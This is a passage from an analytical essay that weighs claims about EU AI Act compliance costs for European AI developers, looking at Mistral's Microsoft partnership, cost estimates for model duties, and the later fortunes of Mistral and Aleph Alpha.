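The record suggests that O's emphasis changed between 2022 and 2023. In 2022 he was ready to accept rules that diverged from America's, but the letter he organised in June 2023 asked for a framework shared with the United States. France chaired the Council in the first half of 2022, and in May, around the end of O's time in office, the French presidency circulated draft text that put duties on providers of general-purpose AI systems. Those duties were tied to possible high-risk uses, and O may have had little to do with the drafting. Still, they applied to the maker of a general system before a customer had chosen a use, which is close to what he campaigned against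 a year later. He never publicly reconciled that text with his later views.

### The Microsoft deal

In February 2024, the month O stopped advising Mistral, the company announced a partnership with Microsoft. Mistral would develop its next models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft would offer Mistral's models to its own customers. Microsoft was also investing €15 million but did not disclose this at first, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Partnership with Mistral AI Survives UK CMA Scrutiny*.

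Mistral was in talks with Microsoft while it lobbied for looser rules, as MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported. The overlap angered people who had negotiated the Act. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote that many of those involved had noticed the American companies lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft.

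Nobody has produced evidence that Mistral's dealings with Microsoft influenced its lobbying on the AI Act. The two companies had separate reasons to want the same thing, and Microsoft had asked for it first. But ministers weighing the case for a sovereign European champion in November 2023 would have wanted to know that Mistral was negotiating with Microsoft, and it is hard to see why Mistral should get the benefit of the doubt on that point.

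The investment itself gave Microsoft little control. At Mistral's December valuation, €15 million would buy less than 1 per cent of the company. Britain's competition authority decided in May 2024 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. A competition lawyer quoted in The Hill's *UK watchdog decides not to investigate Microsoft’s AI partnership with France’s Mistral* took this to mean that Microsoft had not gained enough influence over Mistral.

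Mistral's reliance on Azure is more awkward for O's argument. He told the 2026 inquiry that Europe's lag in cloud computing was probably one of its biggest problems, and that whoever controls the infrastructure becomes a gatekeeper. By that standard, Mistral had accepted the kind of dependence its supporters said it would help Europe escape.

Nobody asked O about Microsoft at the hearing, but he answered a similar objection about Doctolib, a French medical booking service that stores data with Amazon. He said he would rather book through Doctolib on Amazon's servers than through Google, because "you have to start somewhere". He also said that Mistral had since put more money into its own computing hardware than Europe's cloud companies could afford.

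## Were the rules a mortal threat to European AI companies?

O's warning that the AI Act could kill Mistral depends on what compliance would have cost. The Future Society, an AI policy organisation, published one estimate shortly before the final trilogue in its memo *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023). The memo priced Parliament's Article 28b, the version O had attacked, because it was the most demanding text under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, a tenth of the final Act's threshold for systemic risk, the memo's figures add up to about €824,000.

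| Item | Estimate | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | Two specialist testers and three legal and operations staff for three months |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | Independent experts, including a second attempt after a failed first one |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | Technical documents and a system for recording compliance |

The researchers estimated that such a model would take an investment of about €61 million, so compliance would add 1.34 per cent to the cost. For a model trained with a hundred times as much computation, the investment rises to about €2 billion, but the cost of compliance rises only to €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of the investment.

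Some of their assumptions exaggerate the burden. They used San Francisco salaries, which they put at two to three times European ones, and set specialist testers' pay to match the best-paid comparable post they could find at Anthropic. Other assumptions understate the burden. They gave every model €41 million in labour costs, half of OpenAI's staff bill for 2022 and two-thirds of the €61 million, and assumed developers buy their chips rather than rent them. A start-up would have spent much less on its model, so the same compliance bill would have been a larger share of its spending. With labour costs of €5 million, for example, the share is a little over 3 per cent.

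The Future Society called its estimate "back-of-the-envelope", and it also left out the cost of checking training data for bias and summarising copyrighted material. More importantly, it assumed that the model would eventually pass its evaluation. If regulators had set Article 28b's undefined "appropriate" levels of predictability and interpretability higher than any language model could reach, a developer would have lost the European market, which is far worse than a bill for €824,000. O's description of the rules as a de facto ban makes most sense if the standards were that strict. But Article 28b also required that the "generally acknowledged state of the art" be taken into account, so an impossible standard was unlikely. Until the standards were set, a start-up's investors would still have had to guess how strict they would be.

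### Hacker's 1 per cent

In Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, took the 1 per cent estimate from a study of models trained with 10^24 operations. That study is very probably The Future Society's memo, since the training scale and the result both match, so the two figures should not count as independent estimates. Hacker concluded that everyone, including Mistral and Aleph Alpha, "can and should" spend that much on basic safety.

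He had signed O's letter in June. Its German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), lists him as a signatory below a complaint about disproportionate compliance costs. By December he was calling the minimum duties in the final deal "a tiger too toothless". He could hold both positions because the June letter had accepted safety tests before release and he was not asking for the whole of Article 28b. But he no longer thought cost was a good reason to spare small European developers.

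Other estimates were much larger. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. That figure covered the rules on high-risk uses in the Commission's original draft, which O supports, so it doesn't include the cost of rules on models.

Ben Mueller's €31 billion estimate included the cost of setting up quality management systems. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies making AI systems already had them, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). The Future Society's smaller estimate of €824,000 also included about €330,000 for such a system. An established company that already had one would therefore have paid only about €500,000 for its model, while a new company would have paid the full €824,000.

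### What a fixed cost does to a small developer

According to The Future Society's figures, compliance costs nearly the same for a small model as for a huge one. Suppose, for illustration, that compliance costs €1 million per model. The last column adds a compute threshold that only models costing €100 million or more would reach.

| Cost of developing the model | Burden if every model must comply | Burden with the threshold |
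|---|---|---|
| €5 million | 20% | 0% |
| €20 million | 5% | 0% |
| €100 million | 1% | 1% |
| €1 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Parliament's text had no threshold, so the smallest developer would have carried two hundred times the burden of the largest, relative to what it spends. This is the sound part of O's case against the text. A threshold removes the burden from the smallest developers, for whom it was heaviest. The Future Society estimated that a model at 10^25 operations, where the final Act's heavier duties begin, would take an investment of about €234 million, and that even Article 28b of Parliament's text would have added only 0.42 per cent to this.

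A threshold works less neatly in practice than in the table. The final Act still requires basic documentation for smaller models without an open licence. The threshold is also based on the model rather than the company's finances, so a start-up that trains one very large model has the same duties as Google.

Mistral may have been shorter of staff than of money. Mensch told the parliamentary inquiry on 12 May 2026, the day before O testified, that the company began with about fifteen people, most of them researchers, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026). The five people in The Future Society's estimate would have been a third of that workforce. By the time of the hearing, Mistral had 1,000 employees. Its compliance team also had five people, who handled data protection and copyright as well as the AI Act.

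Mensch called this "jouable" (manageable), though tiresome, for a company of Mistral's size, but he thought a new founder would be frightened and want to leave for the United States. In his view, rules meant to protect European start-ups from American companies end up favouring the Americans, because only solid companies can absorb the extra cost.

This is better evidence for O's argument than anything O said, since Mensch was describing a burden that Mistral had outgrown. But it does not show that the rules threatened Mistral's survival in 2023. The company had raised €105 million before it released a model, and €824,000 is less than 1 per cent of that. Hiring five compliance staff would have been a nuisance and might have delayed a release by weeks or months, but Mistral could have afforded them.

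### Money and market size

O considers a shortage of money a bigger problem for Europe than regulation. He told the Assemblée nationale that Europe had one euro of venture capital for every fifteen in the United States fifteen or twenty years earlier, and one for every three in 2022. He feared that AI had widened the gap again. He wanted more of France's €6.6 trillion in household savings to go into risky companies rather than property and government bonds.

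He also said that annual investment in French start-ups rose from €2 billion in 2016 to about €15 billion in 2022, and gave much of the credit to Macron's flat tax on income from capital. The GDPR, the EU's strict data-protection law, took effect in the middle of that period. Investment might have grown faster without it, but strict digital rules evidently did not stop the growth. Chatelain told O that the inquiry was looking for macroeconomic studies of how such rules affect companies but that nobody had been able to supply any, and O had none either.

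Mensch, by contrast, told the inquiry that the main burden was the lack of a single market. Mistral had to set up a legal entity in each of about ten European countries, each with its own labour law, taxes and rules on stock options, and he had signed hundreds of documents to do it. Customers in Europe are also smaller. Europe has about sixty telecoms operators and the United States has three, he said, so each American operator can spend far more on AI.

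Both men complained about overlapping laws. Mensch said that the GDPR, copyright law and the AI Act set slightly different rules for data from the internet, and that each of 27 countries has its own enforcers. O thought uncertainty about which rule applied was worse for a company than a strict rule. The complaint is reasonable, but it concerns European digital law as a whole, and dropping the duties on models would remove only a small part of that law.

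Economists have mostly written about Europe's lag in general rather than about O's claim. Mario Draghi, an economist and former president of the European Central Bank, blamed a fragmented market, a shortage of risk capital and restrictive regulation in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. That broadly supports O's view of Europe, but it does not show how much damage rules on models alone would do. Those who responded directly to O or Mistral on cost included lawyers such as Hacker and Ringe, and Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia.

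Hacker and O agree on money. Hacker wrote that the most important gap in the December 2023 deal, economically, was the lack of public investment, and he wanted billions of euros for computing, chips and keeping talented people in Europe.

### The rules since August 2025

The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. A month earlier, a coalition of 60 European companies had asked for a two-year pause on these duties and those for high-risk uses, calling the EU's rules "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex". The news site BeBeez reported that Mistral's founders were among the signatories. The venture capital firm General Catalyst, one of Mistral's investors, had brought the coalition together.

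The model duties started on time anyway, and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for such models. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that EU officials promised signatories simpler compliance and greater legal certainty, while other developers would have to demonstrate compliance in their own way. A company that wants a law delayed can still choose the easiest way to comply, so the signature does not show that Mistral had come to like the rules.

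In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. The start date for the model duties did not change, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. This is nearly the reverse of what O wanted, because Europe now applies its rules on models and has postponed many of its rules on uses, including some that he thinks should protect children.

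### Mistral under the Act

Five weeks after the Commission gained those powers, Mistral announced it had raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* calls this the largest equity round by any European technology company. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that the round nearly doubled Mistral's valuation, which Mensch had put at €12 billion in May. He told the inquiry then that Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026 and hoped to reach €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. About three-quarters of its sales were in Europe, so it could not have escaped the Act by moving its head office.

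The investors illustrate O's point about capital. Samsung led the round, and the American firms Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz took part. Mensch had told the inquiry that American venture capital funds held less than 30 per cent of Mistral and that he would gladly have taken European ones, "but there weren't any". That is less true now. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* that the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission set up, co-led the September round. The EU was thus helping to finance Mistral while regulating its models.

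In October 2026 Mistral released Large 4, its biggest model so far, with a trillion parameters. Mistral describes it as competitive with the world's strongest open models, which are Chinese, and well ahead of any other open model from the United States or Europe. It is still behind the leading closed models. According to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, Mistral is selling Large 4 to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. Those worries have probably helped Mistral more than the Act has hurt it.

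Large 4 may also bring Mistral under the heavier rules. The model uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token, so by the usual rule of thumb it would reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after training on about 34 trillion tokens. That is a plausible amount for a model of this kind. Even if the extra duties cost Mistral several million euros a year, that would be well under 1 per cent of its research budget.

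### Aleph Alpha's retreat

Aleph Alpha did worse. It shifted from building the most advanced models towards software that helps customers use AI. Its 2023 revenue was below €1 million, according to *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 中财网. Its founder, Andrulis, told Bloomberg in September 2024 that having a European language model was not enough as a business model and did not justify the investment. He said this almost a year before any of the Act's model duties applied.

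The Future Society's estimate looks less negligible next to this revenue figure, since a compliance bill of €824,000 would have been about as large as Aleph Alpha's revenue for the year. But a company with so little revenue depends on its investors' money, and Aleph Alpha had just announced a package of more than $500 million. Its problem was that it had very few customers, and lighter rules would not have changed that.

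On 16 September 2026 Aleph Alpha signed an agreement to merge with Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells AI to companies and governments. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the merged company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The Schwarz Group, which had already backed Aleph Alpha, is to invest €500 million and supply computing power through its cloud business, 中财网 reports. The deal still needed regulators' approval when the companies signed it.

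Cohere (2026) presents the merger as a transatlantic alliance with safeguards for digital sovereignty. Aleph Alpha still makes models, and in early October it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). But Aleph Alpha, one of the two companies that governments defended in 2023 as European champions, is giving up its independence. O had feared something like this, though he expected regulation to be the cause and the winners to be American or Chinese.

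### Could Mistral have started after the Act?

At O's hearing, Chatelain said she was delighted that the Act had not stopped Mistral from growing. O replied that Mistral was older than the Act, had already raised several hundred million euros and was no longer a start-up. He said it was "a very good question" whether anyone could have created Mistral after the Act.

He has a point. Mistral's success is weak evidence about whether Parliament's draft would have been dangerous, because Mistral never had to comply with Article 28b. Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024) counts 25 requirements in the final Act, slightly more than the 22 in Parliament's text, but most of them only oblige developers to hand over information. The few others depend on whether the developer's model poses a systemic risk. Article 28b would have required much more, even for Mistral's first small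 model.

Mistral is also a poor test of O's claim that the rules mainly hurt small newcomers, because it was unusually well funded from the start. A list of European companies would omit any startup whose founder gave up or moved to California.

The timing of Mistral's funding counts somewhat against O's argument. Its first investors committed their money in the month that Parliament adopted Article 28b. They may have expected governments to soften the text, but the prospect of strict rules did not deter them. The second round came two days after the political deal, so those investors could already have known that the rules would be milder.

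O also gave an example that counts against his argument. He told the inquiry that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and another signatory of the June 2023 letter, had recently founded a start-up and raised €1 billion within weeks "on a simple idea". By then the model duties had applied for more than half a year. LeCun is one of the most famous researchers in the field, so his case is weak evidence of how an unknown founder with €5 million would fare. But O's question was about Mistral, whose founders were not unknown either.

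A better test would track how many small European developers began training general-purpose models before and after August 2025, how much they spent on compliance and how many left. Mensch told the inquiry that France was losing many entrepreneurs, but neither he nor O gave a number.
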